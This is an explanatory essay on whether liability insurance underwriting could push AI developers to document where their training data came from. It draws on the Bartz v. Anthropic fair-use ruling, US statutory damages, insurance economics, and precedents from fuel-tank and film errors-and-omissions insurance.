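# Can liability underwriting make AI developers document training data provenance?

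## What is training data provenance, and what would an insurer be covering?

Training data provenance is a record of where each part of an AI model's training set came from, how the developer obtained it and on what legal basis the developer used it. It matters because companies that train generative models (systems that produce text, images, music or video) copy very large numbers of works, and some of the owners have sued. Liability insurance pays a business's legal costs and damages when others sue it. Before selling a policy, an insurer underwrites the risk, deciding whether to accept it, on what terms and at what price. In some trades, such as film, insurers will not issue a policy until the applicant documents its rights. Whether insurers could get similar documents from AI developers depends on what the record would contain and which losses a policy would cover.

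### One book's route into a model

Language models learn from tokens, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* describes as numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. During training, the model predicts each next token, and software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its output. This takes a great deal of text; the Office cites a 2022 Google model that learned from more than 2 billion documents, including 4 million books that made up about a fifth of the dataset by size. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the finished weights do not by default link back to the documents a model learned from. A developer that does not record its sources at the time cannot simply look them up in the model later.

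A lawsuit has made one such route public. Andrea Bartz, a novelist, and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in August 2024. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what the company did with their books. Anthropic obtained Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* four times. Early in 2021 a cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. All three collections contained the novel. From 2024 Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, many of them used, including *The Lost Night*. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

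Anthropic put the files in a central library that it meant to keep forever. Engineers chose subsets of the library for "data mixes", the blends of text used to train particular models. They made a working copy of each chosen book, then a cleaned copy without headers, page numbers and repeated passages. They converted the cleaned copy into a tokenised one, which was copied repeatedly during training. The authors argued that each trained model also held a "compressed" copy, and the judge assumed this was true for his ruling. Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate the number of copies. At least one book by each author went through every stage, but the order does not identify which of Bartz's novels went into which model.

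### What a full record would hold

A full record would have an entry for each copy the developer acquired. The court's account gives most of the details needed for two of the copies of *The Lost Night*.

| Entry | Copy from LibGen | Copy from a printed book |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Pirate library | Book distributor or retailer |
| Date | June 2021 | 2024 or later |
| Means of acquisition | Download | Purchase, then a scan that destroyed the paper |
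| Licence or legal theory | No licence; Anthropic argued fair use | No licence; ownership of the printed copy, and fair use |
| Filtering | Headers, page numbers and duplicates, if selected for training | The same |
| Copies kept | Library file, plus any training copies | The same |
| Model runs | At least two subsets of LibGen used in training; titles not stated | At least three subsets of scanned books used in training; titles not stated |

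The last line is the weakest, but Anthropic had information about it. In the lawsuit, the company produced a spreadsheet showing the composition of various data mixes, then clawed it back.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses "lineage" for what happened to the data and "provenance" for its origin, ownership and rights. An insurer would want records of both, since the copy that leads to a lawsuit may be one the developer made itself, years after the first download.

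Industry has already proposed a format in the Data & Trust Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023), which call for metadata on eight points: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, by Bobbit, who co-chairs a committee on these standards at the standards body OASIS, presents data as the supply chain for AI models. However, the standards attach an identifier to each dataset, and a dataset can be very large. From an accurate entry for LibGen, an underwriter could tell that the source was a risk, but not which authors' books it contained.

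The line for licences needs care because developers often receive data that several other people have already repackaged. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced popular datasets back to their creators and compared the original licences with the labels on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets. For 66% of the licences analysed, the label gave a different use category from the one the original author had chosen, often a more permissive one. A developer that copies a wrong label repeats the error in its own records. Lawyers in older copyright industries guard against this with a chain of title, the unbroken series of documents that passes rights in a work from its first owner to the present user.

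### Four kinds of legal exposure

Copying works to train on them is the most general exposure. The Copyright Office concluded that both collecting the data and training on it involve the owner's exclusive right to reproduce a work, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025). A developer then has to rely on a licence or on fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use, but that is one district court's ruling and doesn't affect other countries' law. In Britain, Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator, and the High Court largely sided with Stability. The court did not decide whether unlicensed training infringes UK copyright, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Creates Insurance Exposures Beyond Cyber*.

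How the developer acquired its copies is a separate question from whether it could train on them. The judge who excused the training also excused the scanning of books that Anthropic had bought, but he did not excuse the pirated library. He added that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of having stolen it earlier. The same company therefore got opposite legal results for the same novel, depending on the source and means of acquisition, both listed in the table above. This is the best reason an insurer has to ask for provenance.

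A third exposure arises when a model's output reproduces a protected work. Bartz and the other plaintiffs did not allege this, and the judge remarked that it would have been a different case if they had. A provenance record helps less here, because it can show whether the work was in the training set, but the claim depends on what the model produced. The claim can also be brought against the business that published the output, as well as the developer.

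Plaintiffs have brought privacy claims alleging that developers trained models on private information, as Ferguson and Gammell note in a survey of AI risks for insurers. A copyright licence does not answer such a claim, because a publisher can license an archive of articles or photographs without being able to consent on behalf of the people who appear in them.

### How statutory damages multiply

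US copyright law makes the first two exposures unusually hard to insure. Under section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), a copyright owner may elect statutory damages instead of proving actual losses. The court awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed. It may go up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, or down to $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to suspect infringement. Each work supports one award however many copies there are, so the five pirated copies of Bartz's *The Herd* in Anthropic's library would support a single award. Section 412 of the same title generally bars statutory damages unless the owner registered the copyright before the infringement or within three months of publication.

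These modest per-book sums become enormous across a corpus. The table shows the totals for 500,000 works, roughly the number in Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors, and for the 4 million books in the Google model described above.

| Award per work | 500,000 works | 4 million works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (innocent) | $100 million | $800 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $375 million | $3 billion |
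| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $15 billion | $120 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $75 billion | $600 billion |

The right-hand column is an upper bound for an extreme case, because many of the 4 million books will have no timely registration or no copyright at all, and a court might find fair use. In Anthropic's case, the count fell from more than seven million pirated files to about 500,000 works covered by the settlement. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray estimated before the settlement that the company's potential exposure was up to tens of billions of dollars.

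The wide range of possible awards is as much a problem for an underwriter as the maximum. Samuelson and Wheatland, two legal scholars, describe the United States as an outlier in letting plaintiffs choose statutory damages, and they find that the statute gives courts little guidance on where in the range to set an award. The highest award is 200 times the ordinary minimum, so even an insurer that knew exactly how many registered works a corpus contained could not estimate the loss to within a factor of 100.

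### How a liability policy works

The buyer of an insurance policy pays a small, certain amount in return for a promise to cover a larger, uncertain loss. AmGUARD Insurance Company (2024), for example, charged a premium of $4,153 for one year of general liability cover in a policy it wrote for the city of Kirkland, Washington. For a larger or more unusual risk, the process starts with an application, in which the applicant answers the underwriter's questions. The answers are representations, meaning statements of fact on which the insurer relies. If one of them is materially false, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy.

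The underwriter then sets the premium, the limit and the retention. The limit is the most the policy will pay, and the retention is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears. If a developer buys a limit of $10 million above a retention of $1 million and then loses a case for $15 million, the developer pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the developer pays the remaining $4 million. The same policy would cover less than 3% of a loss equal to the $375 million minimum in the table above. The underwriter can also add exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of claim from the policy.

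Timing matters more for training data than for most risks because years may pass between a download and a lawsuit. The standard US general liability form has come in two versions since 1986 (PropertyCasualty360, *History of the CGL Policy*, 2017). An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during its term, whenever the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during its term, usually only for acts after a stated retroactive date, and may allow extra time to report claims after it ends (PropertyCasualty360, 2013). The Bartz lawsuit was filed in August 2024. A claims-made policy in force that month, with a retroactive date of January 1, 2022, could have covered the Pirate Library Mirror download of July 2022 but not the Books3 and LibGen downloads of 2021. Occurrence coverage would depend on the policies the company bought in 2021 and 2022, before most insurers had considered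 generative AI.

When someone brings a claim against the policyholder, the policyholder notifies the insurer. The insurer either defends the case or reimburses the cost of defence, and pays any covered settlement or judgment up to the policy limit. It may also dispute that the policy applies.

### Which existing policies might respond

Much of the cover that developers could invoke is "silent", meaning that an older policy neither mentions nor excludes the new risk. General liability insurance, the most common kind of business policy, is a poor fit. The *Commercial General Liability Coverage Form* (2006) from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for US insurers, covers copyright infringement only in the policyholder's advertisements. A policy of this type held by the City of Everett, Washington, also has exclusions for knowing violations of another's rights and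 for policyholders in media and internet businesses. IPWatchdog's *Make Sure You're Covered for the AI Copyright Fight* (2025) identifies another possible gap in the standard form, for AI output. Crawford's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) reports that since January 2026 insurers have been able to add ISO clauses that exclude generative AI claims outright.

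Errors-and-omissions insurance is more promising. It covers claims that a professional service or published work wronged someone, and it comes in versions for technology companies and for media companies. Covington's *Generative AI Loss Adds New Risk Area to Insurance Policies* (2023) examines a technology form from Philadelphia Insurance. An optional media addition covers copyright infringement and plagiarism, but the form itself excludes copyright claims that arise from software or computer hardware. A coverage dispute could depend on whether a model's weights count as software under that exclusion. Media liability policies cover infringement more directly, but insurers designed them for works that a company publishes, so they suit a claim about a model's output better than a claim about a library that customers never see. Some insurers also sell policies specifically for intellectual property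 claims.

Cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches and attacks on computer systems. The Covington lawyers thought a claim over training data would not fit neatly into ISO's basic cyber form, while many specialised cyber policies extend to "media acts" that include unauthorised use of copyrighted material. Many also cover regulatory liability, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating the New Frontier* (2024), and that could help with a privacy investigation. No single policy clearly covers all four exposures, and a developer would probably have to argue for its cover after being sued, when it is too late for the insurer to ask where the data came from.

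### Keeping a record, showing it and publishing it

A developer may keep a record of its training data for its own use, show it to an insurer in confidence, or publish it, though discussions of documentation tend to treat these as one act. IBM has an internal "data clearance" process that applies controls to datasets, documents their lineage and sets rules for reuse. It also tested the Data & Trust Alliance's standards in the hope of handling requests faster. A company can do all of this without publishing any of it.

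Publication is much rarer. Hohensinner and colleagues observe that the major developers of language models keep the origins of their data secret for economic and proprietary reasons. Music models show a similar pattern. In the tables of *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), 43 of the 105 rows carry only a code for undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data. That figure measures what developers disclose, not what records they keep. Anthropic's spreadsheet of data mixes became public only because authors sued.

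Showing a record to an insurer differs from both. The reader is a single firm with its own money at stake, and the developer can insist on confidentiality but can lose its cover if it answers falsely. The underwriter might accept a summary, a sample of licences or a lawyer's opinion. A developer that hides its sources from competitors could agree to those terms, but one that fears lawsuits might hesitate to create a document that a plaintiff could later demand. Rights holders would learn nothing unless the developer also chose to publish.

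## How can an insurer change what a policyholder does?

An insurer that reads a developer's records in confidence may make the developer more careful by asking questions, but its promise to pay part of any later loss may have the opposite effect, because a company that does not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this drop in care moral hazard, and the worry is old. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, notes that people in the early nineteenth century would have thought such insurance immoral, and that the Soviet Union banned it completely. Yet by 1990 liability insurers were making more than 90% of all payments to people who won or settled injury and similar claims in the United States, without obvious damage to the legal system.

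### What the insurer can see

In Shavell's explanation, the effect of insurance on a policyholder's care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. A precaution that costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7% is worth taking, because it lowers the expected loss by $3,000. If the insurer can see the precaution, it can cut the price of full cover from $10,000 to $7,000. The policyholder will then spend the $1,000 to get the discount, so insurance doesn't weaken the incentive to take the precaution.

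A fully covered policyholder has no reason to pay for a precaution the insurer cannot see, so the fair premium (the amount that just matches expected claims) stays at $10,000. The insurer can address this by selling less cover. A policyholder with $60,000 of cover still has $40,000 at stake, so the precaution saves it $1,200 on average, more than its $1,000 cost. The insurer can therefore assume a 7% risk and charge $4,200. Many buyers will prefer this to full cover at $10,000. Partial cover does not always work, since some buyers would have to keep so much of the risk that the policy would no longer appeal to them.

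In this theory, documenting the provenance of training data is itself a precaution, because a developer that checks its sources may avoid pirated ones. The record also lets an underwriter see that the developer took this precaution. A developer that checks its sources but writes nothing down has reduced its risk without being able to prove it, so it cannot expect a lower premium.

### The insurer's tools

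Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven insurer activities that can work like regulation, including pricing, contract design, claims management and research. The simplest tool is the retention, the part of a loss the policyholder pays itself. For training data, the policy limit probably matters more, because a developer with a low limit would still bear most of a large loss and keep most of its reason to be careful.

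An insurer can also charge careful policyholders less. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) compares such premiums to a tax on risk. According to their shorter version for the Cato Institute, the advantage over a uniform rule is that the insurer only has to price the precaution, and each policyholder decides whether it is worth the cost. A company that trained on a few licensed archives could document them cheaply and take the discount, while one that copied much of the web might pay the higher premium. Car insurers often give a 20% discount for Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives a precedent for AI from commercial property, where owners facing higher premiums installed new roofs and accepted larger deductibles.

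Many insurers also raise the premium after a claim, which is called experience rating. This works poorly when claims arrive years after the conduct that caused them. A higher premium after the 2024 lawsuit against Anthropic would have come too late to affect the LibGen download, and by then the company could have changed insurers.

An insurer can also set a condition of cover, refusing to sell or renew the policy until the applicant has done something specific. The applicant then risks losing all its cover instead of a discount, but only if it needs the policy and cannot buy one from a less demanding insurer.

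Insurers can inspect applicants to check what they report. Underwriters of pollution risks send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how the operator disposes of waste. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, goes further by keeping nuclear engineers on staff, inspecting plants regularly and using the results to set premiums (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

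Refusing to pay claims is probably the most relevant tool for training data, because the insurer doesn't have to check everything in advance. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe insurers that accept the answers on an application unless something looks wrong, investigate closely only when a policyholder makes a claim, and may then cancel the policy over a false answer. Applicants know this when they fill in the form. Shavell adds that an insurer that can observe care only after an accident can write a policy that denies cover to anyone who skipped a stipulated precaution, and that this gives the same incentive as a premium linked to care. A copyright lawsuit produces this kind of late evidence. Judge Alsup's order describes Anthropic's downloads by source and date, so any insurer that had asked about pirated sources could have checked the answer against it.

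Shavell also expects policies to exclude wrongdoing that the policyholder could easily have avoided, such as a company's deliberate decision to ignore a safety rule, because covering it would add more to the premium than avoiding it would cost. By that reasoning, an insurer would be more willing to cover a developer that relied on an incorrect licence label than one whose staff knowingly downloaded a pirate library.

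Finally, insurers pay for research. US car insurers fund an institute that tests how vehicles perform in crashes, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Much of the fire code originated with insurers. An equivalent for AI might be a shared register of pirated collections and mislabelled datasets, though no insurer would gain much by paying for it alone.

### A developer with $1.5 billion at stake

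An invented example shows how much an insurer's influence depends on price. Suppose a developer could lose $1.5 billion to claims over its training data. The chance of that loss is 10% without provenance records and 4% with them, and the records cost $80 million. The developer cares only about average costs, and the insurer charges fair premiums.

Without insurance, keeping provenance records cuts the developer's expected loss from $150 million to $60 million. That $90 million saving is more than the records cost, so the developer keeps them. Suppose it then buys $300 million of cover at a premium that is the same with or without records. On the $1.2 billion of potential loss it still bears, records save only $72 million, which is less than they cost, so it stops keeping them. If the insurer instead charges $30 million without records and $12 million with them, the lower premium brings the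 saving back to $90 million, and the developer keeps records again.

| | No insurance | $300m cover, flat premium | $300m cover, premium depends on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on the developer's own losses | $90m | $72m | $72m |
| Saving on the premium | none | none | $18m |
| Total saving from records | $90m | $72m | $90m |
| Cost of records | $80m | $80m | $80m |
| Does the developer keep records? | Yes | No | Yes |

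The first and last columns have the same total. Careful pricing restores the incentive that cover removed, but adds no further incentive. If records cost $95 million, the developer would not keep them in any of the three cases. A small flat-rate policy is fairly harmless in this example, because cover changes the developer's decision only when the limit passes about $167 million, where the saving on its remaining exposure drops below $80 million.

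### Does insurance reduce harm, or only limit its own damage?

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate conduct better than government, because they have better information and stronger reasons to use it. Agencies inspect only a small sample of what they regulate, and courts hear only the disputes people bring to them. An insurer profits from every loss it prevents after it has collected the premium. It can also win customers by finding a cheap precaution, requiring it, and cutting the premium by more than the precaution costs. They cite workers' compensation, where there is some direct evidence that experience rating made workplaces safer, especially in larger firms. They also accept that insurers' incentives sometimes differ from society's.

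In the invented example, this argument works if the insurer knows something the developer does not. A developer that had never estimated the cost of a lawsuit might learn from its premium that records were worth $90 million. The argument also works if the insurer can make record-keeping cheaper, for example by supplying a standard format and a list of known sources of pirated material.

Abraham and Schwarcz, two other legal scholars, replied in 2022 that these claims are too optimistic, because most of what insurers do only limits the damage that insurance itself causes. Their test is whether there is less harm than there would have been without insurance. On this view a retention is hardly a tool, since it is a part of the loss that the insurer declined to cover. Trout, who reports that argument, answers that even small retentions can change behaviour out of proportion to their size. Abraham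 and Schwarcz also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in prevention, because an insurer that pays to make a policyholder safer may then lose it to a rival offering a lower premium.

The example supports Abraham and Schwarcz for a developer that can pay its debts and judges its risks correctly. Many companies do neither.

### A developer that could not pay

A smaller company with $50 million in assets might face the same chance of a $1.5 billion loss. Its corpus is simpler, so records cost $15 million. They are worth keeping from society's point of view, since they reduce the expected loss by $90 million. But the company cannot lose more than it has. Uninsured, it expects to lose $5 million without records and $2 million with them. Records would save it only $3 million, less than they cost, so it doesn't keep them. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

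Now suppose the law requires the company to carry $300 million of cover, and keeping records cuts the premium by $18 million, from $30 million to $12 million. A loss of $1.5 billion would still use up the company's own assets as well as the cover, so the $3 million saving remains. Because of the insurance, records now save $21 million and cost $15 million, so the company has an incentive to keep them that it did not have before, and it does so.

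Trout mentions that money spent on precautions is no longer available to pay damages, which makes precautions a little cheaper for a company close to bankruptcy. Premiums have a similar effect. Including both reduces the advantage of keeping records from $6 million to about $4 million, which doesn't change the decision.

The result depends on insurance being compulsory. If it had a choice, the company would not spend $12 million or more on insurance to avoid an expected loss of $5 million, especially when the cover would not save it from bankruptcy. Shavell makes the same point about a person with $20,000 who faces a possible $100,000 liability: four-fifths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that person could not have paid. The result also depends on the insurer being able to check the records, because with a flat premium the company would be back to a saving of $3 million.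 Shavell shows that compulsory full cover from an insurer that cannot observe care can remove the incentive to take care altogether.

In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) reach a similar conclusion about pollution. Small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt, and insurance can produce the right level of care where fines and direct rules do not.

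### Trout's model of a net regulatory effect

Trout generalises from the small company with a model that starts with the care a firm would take in an ideal market with perfect courts. The model then subtracts the care the firm neglects for reasons such as being judgment-proof, expecting a government bailout, racing competitors or being overconfident. Insurance reduces care further through moral hazard, while the insurer's efforts add some back. There is a "net regulatory effect" when those efforts more than make up for the moral hazard, so that firms take more care than they would without insurance. This is possible only if something was already distorting the firm's choices, as was true of the small company in the example but not the large one. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has a professional interest in the answer, although the company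 did not fund the research.

Trout finds several distortions among leading AI developers, including a race for market share and founders who underestimate risk. Suppose the large developer's founder believes that the chance of a loss is 5% without records and 2% with them, half the true figures. Records seem to save only $45 million, so the company skips them. An insurer that prices $300 million of cover on the true risk raises the apparent saving to $54 million, which is still too little. The limit would have to reach about $1.17 billion for the premium discount to change the founder's mind, and an overconfident founder is unlikely to buy that much cover voluntarily. A small policy, even if accurately priced, may therefore have no effect on the companies that most need correcting.

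Insurers' success also depends on other conditions, and training data meets only some of them. Trout expects more effort from specialised insurers, and most of all from mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. Trout also thinks insurers do best when the law is stable and liability is strict, meaning it does not require proof of carelessness. Liability for copyright infringement is strict, but the fair use defence leaves the law on training unsettled.

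Trout's model predicts little benefit from insurance for small, frequent harms, and Trout gives an AI model reproducing copyrighted material as an example. That classification may suit claims about individual outputs, but claims about acquiring a whole library can easily exceed $100 million, Trout's threshold for a catastrophic loss.

The most serious risk in the model is that an insurer can save money by helping a client avoid being sued or found liable, because it pays for liability rather than harm. Trout cites findings that cyber insurers helped firms hire lawyers who kept damaging information out of sight. An insurer that worries mainly about what plaintiffs could find might prefer its clients to write less down.

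### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that pricing changes behaviour comes from petrol stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks, which corrode and can contaminate drinking water. From the late 1980s the US government required tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to help them. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's age or condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its owners had to buy private insurance.

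The private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997, cover for a new three-tank fibreglass system cost $825 to $1,350, depending on the insurer. For a 1975 bare steel system, two insurers charged $3,800 and $5,610, and a third refused to cover it. At these prices, replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved the owner about $3,300 in premiums, while doing the work early cost the owner an estimated $2,700.

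The researchers compared reported leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records on some 236,000 tanks.

| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

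Leaks fell everywhere, partly because of new federal standards for tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that difference avoided more than 3,000 leaks and about $400 million in clean-up costs. About half of the extra reduction came from stations that stayed open throughout, which retired more of their tanks. The other half came from stations that eventually closed, because Michigan's most leak-prone sites closed sooner.

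Yin and colleagues could not rule out that Michigan's owners reported a smaller share of their leaks after the switch. They thought it unlikely, because the penalty for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. They had no data on maintenance, so they could only infer that it had improved. Michigan was also the only state in the comparison that changed its system, and it began with older tanks and more leaks, which gave it more room to improve.

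The choice of comparison matters more than any of these gaps for the debate about regulation by insurance. Michigan's owners moved from flat-rate public cover to risk-priced private cover, which in the invented example is a move from the second column to the third. Nobody in the study was uninsured. The result therefore shows only that risk pricing is better than flat pricing, which Abraham and Schwarcz could accept, although Trout counts it as evidence of a net regulatory effect. Tanks are also a favourable case for insurers, because their age and material are easy to check.

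### Directors' insurers that did not monitor

Directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company's managers, is a less encouraging precedent. The risk comes from the judgment and honesty of people inside a large company, as it does when staff choose training data. *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) found that these insurers did almost no monitoring of how their clients were run, despite good theoretical reasons to expect it. The finding came from interviews with brokers, underwriters and others in the trade (Insurance Journal, 2007). The insurers did not require or provide measures to prevent losses, and they let clients choose their own defence lawyers. The essay *Failed Governance* (2018), a review of the same researchers' later book, adds that premiums did not vary with risk either.

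Part of Baker and Griffith's explanation is that managers buy the cover for their own benefit at shareholders' expense, so they have little reason to choose an insurer that would supervise them. Verstein (2022) argues instead, in *Changing Guards*, that insurers expect to keep the same client for years, so they can ignore bad governance and recover their losses through later premiums. Verstein proposes requiring companies to change insurers regularly.

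The interviews are good evidence that insurers did not monitor. They cannot show how the insurance affected managers' conduct, because almost all public companies have it, which leaves no uninsured group for comparison. They also leave it unclear whether insurers did not monitor because managers avoid demanding insurers or because insurers count on recovering losses through later premiums. In the first case, an AI developer's executives could also avoid demanding insurers. In the second, insurers might be stricter with AI developers, because one copyright loss could be too large to recover from a single client.

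### Anaesthesia and the use of claims files

Medicine has a much-admired example of research by insurers. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started its Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists reviewed malpractice insurers' files on finished cases. The files brought together accidents too rare for any one hospital to study. Many involved patients who did not get enough oxygen, and reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented a large share of them. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and anaesthetists' insurance premiums later fell.

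It is hard to say how much of this the project caused. Devices that measure oxygen in the blood were spreading at the same time, and the standards came out early in the review. Claims files also contain only cases that led to a claim, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. The profession ran the review and set the standards, while insurers mainly contributed by opening their files. A similar project for training data would need many closed claims, and the first large ones are recent.

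### Moral hazard measured directly

Pollution insurance in China provides a more direct test of whether cover makes firms careless, because it measures care itself, whereas the Michigan study had to infer it from leaks. Policies promoting environmental liability insurance took effect at different times, so *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) could compare firms before and after adoption with firms not yet affected. It found that the policies significantly reduced firms' efforts to treat water pollution. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the insurance from that of anything else officials changed at the same time.

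Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, studied a Shenzhen rule that required electroplating and circuit-board firms to buy pollution cover. Relative to other industries and to a neighbouring city without such a rule, environmental violations fell by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72%, although only about half the firms bought the insurance. The researchers attribute this fall to firms' concern about future premiums. Within the two industries, though, insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones. Insured firms may have taken less care once they were covered (moral hazard), but the evidence for this is only suggestive, because riskier firms may have been more likely to buy cover.

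Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to want insurance most when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Monitoring can reverse this by attracting safer buyers. Jin and Vasserman's study of US car insurance, as summarised by Trout, found that drivers who let their insurer track them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once they were tracked. If AI developers behaved the same way, the first to show an insurer their records would be those with the least to hide, and the insurer would learn least about the companies whose data was most likely to lead to a claim.

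## How did film and land-title insurers come to demand proof of ownership?

Film producers have little choice about showing an insurer their records, whereas risky drivers can decline monitoring. Hodgson (2008), in *A Production Lawyer's Guide to Obtaining E&O Insurance and Preventing Litigation*, reports that virtually every film and television show sold in North America needs errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance. Insurers expect applicants to have cleared each work before using it, by getting either permission or a reasoned legal opinion that none is needed. Hodgson traces the standard clearance procedures to many years of expensive mistakes by producers. US land-title insurers also check ownership before they sell a policy, while insurers of mortgage securities before 2008 relied heavily on what sellers told them.

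### A film producer's application

One of the first attachments to Travelers Canada's *Producers' or Distributors' Liability Insurance Application* (2013) is a title report. Nobody can copyright a title, but a film with a familiar name may confuse the public and lead to a lawsuit. Wong, in *Errors & Omissions & Rights, Oh My!*, a broker's guide for documentary makers, explains that a search company looks for the same or similar titles in copyright records and across film, television, music and books. A producer who skips the report may still get a policy with narrower cover. On the *Multimedia Production E&O Application* (2011), cover for claims about the title is optional and requires a report. Beazley's *TV, Film, Webisodes & Theatre Producers E&O* form also calls for a legal opinion for films going to the United States.

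The copyright report takes more work because it traces the rights in the novel back to the author. If the author sold the film rights to a studio, which sold them to a second company, which then sold them to the producer, the report should show all three transfers. Each transfer must also have allowed the buyer to pass the rights on. The producer has to disclose any gaps to Travelers Canada, and QBE's *The Solution Application* (2015) includes a similar question.

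The novel's 1962 US copyright ran for 28 years and then needed renewal. If the author died before then, the right to renew went to the heirs, so a sale the author signed in 1970 might not bind them. Travelers Canada therefore asks for the original and renewal dates of any material copyrighted before 1978, and whether the renewal came during the author's lifetime. Hiscox's published clearance procedures call for permission from whoever has the legal right to renew.

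The producer then documents the other parts of the film. The requirements below come from the Travelers Canada and QBE forms.

| Part of the film | What the producer needs |
|---|---|
| Script and other contributed writing | Written agreements, with each writer's warranty that the work infringes nobody's rights |
| Recognisable living people | Signed releases that let the producer edit and fictionalise |
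| Dead people | Permission from heirs or estates, where necessary |
| Existing music | Licences for the composition and the recording |
| Commissioned music | The composer's promise to pay for any claim over its originality |
| Film clips | A licence from the clip's owner, and from the writers, performers and musicians whose work is in it |

The producer must also disclose recent lawsuits, threatened claims, and any licence or release that someone refused to give. Refusals help the underwriter identify people who know about the film and have already objected to it.

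Finally, the producer's lawyer signs a statement to Travelers Canada confirming that they have reviewed the application and the clearance procedures and know of no deficiencies, inaccuracies or omissions. The statement is not a guarantee. On another form, the *Producer's E&O Application* (2011), the producer states whether the clearance lawyer has at least five years' experience in media law. The insurer's own lawyer then reviews the file. Beer, Levy and Rosini, three lawyers who advise documentary makers, say that cover usually takes a week or two to arrange.

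The policy covers mistakes that remain after all this, such as a licence from someone who turns out not to own the rights. It typically excludes wilful violations of the law. Beer and colleagues also expect insurers to exclude later claims by anyone who complained before the policy began. Until 2007, insurers also excluded most unlicensed clips. According to the Center for Media and Social Impact's *Insurer accepts Fair Use claims!*, the broker Debra Kozee said that exceptions were extremely rare and cost much more than the standard premium.

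*Rights Clearance*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists four options for a producer who cannot clear an item: keep trying to license it, replace it, use it differently, or leave it in unlicensed and accept the risk. WIPO also advises screenwriters to annotate their scripts with the source of each borrowed character or event, including the web link and the date they opened it. These notes are very close to a provenance record, and writers make them while they still know where the material came from.

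### Distributors supply the pressure

Many independent producers do not think about this insurance until they have finished the film and a distributor offers a contract requiring it. Beer and colleagues explain that distributors, broadcasters and exhibitors refuse a film without written proof of a policy that covers them as well. The producer may already have promised by contract to pay their losses (an indemnity), but a small production company may have little money to pay with.

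A typical distribution agreement requires at least $1 million of cover per claim and $3 million in total for three years, with a retention of no more than $25,000. Wong gives the same limits with a retention of $10,000. Beer and colleagues put the premium at $2,500 or more. That cannot pay for much investigation, so the producer buys the reports and hires the lawyer, while the insurer only reviews the results.

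Distributors' insurers have the same concern. Philadelphia Insurance's *Film Producer and Distributor* (2023) form requires distributors to state whether they make producers carry errors-and-omissions insurance and provide proof of coverage.

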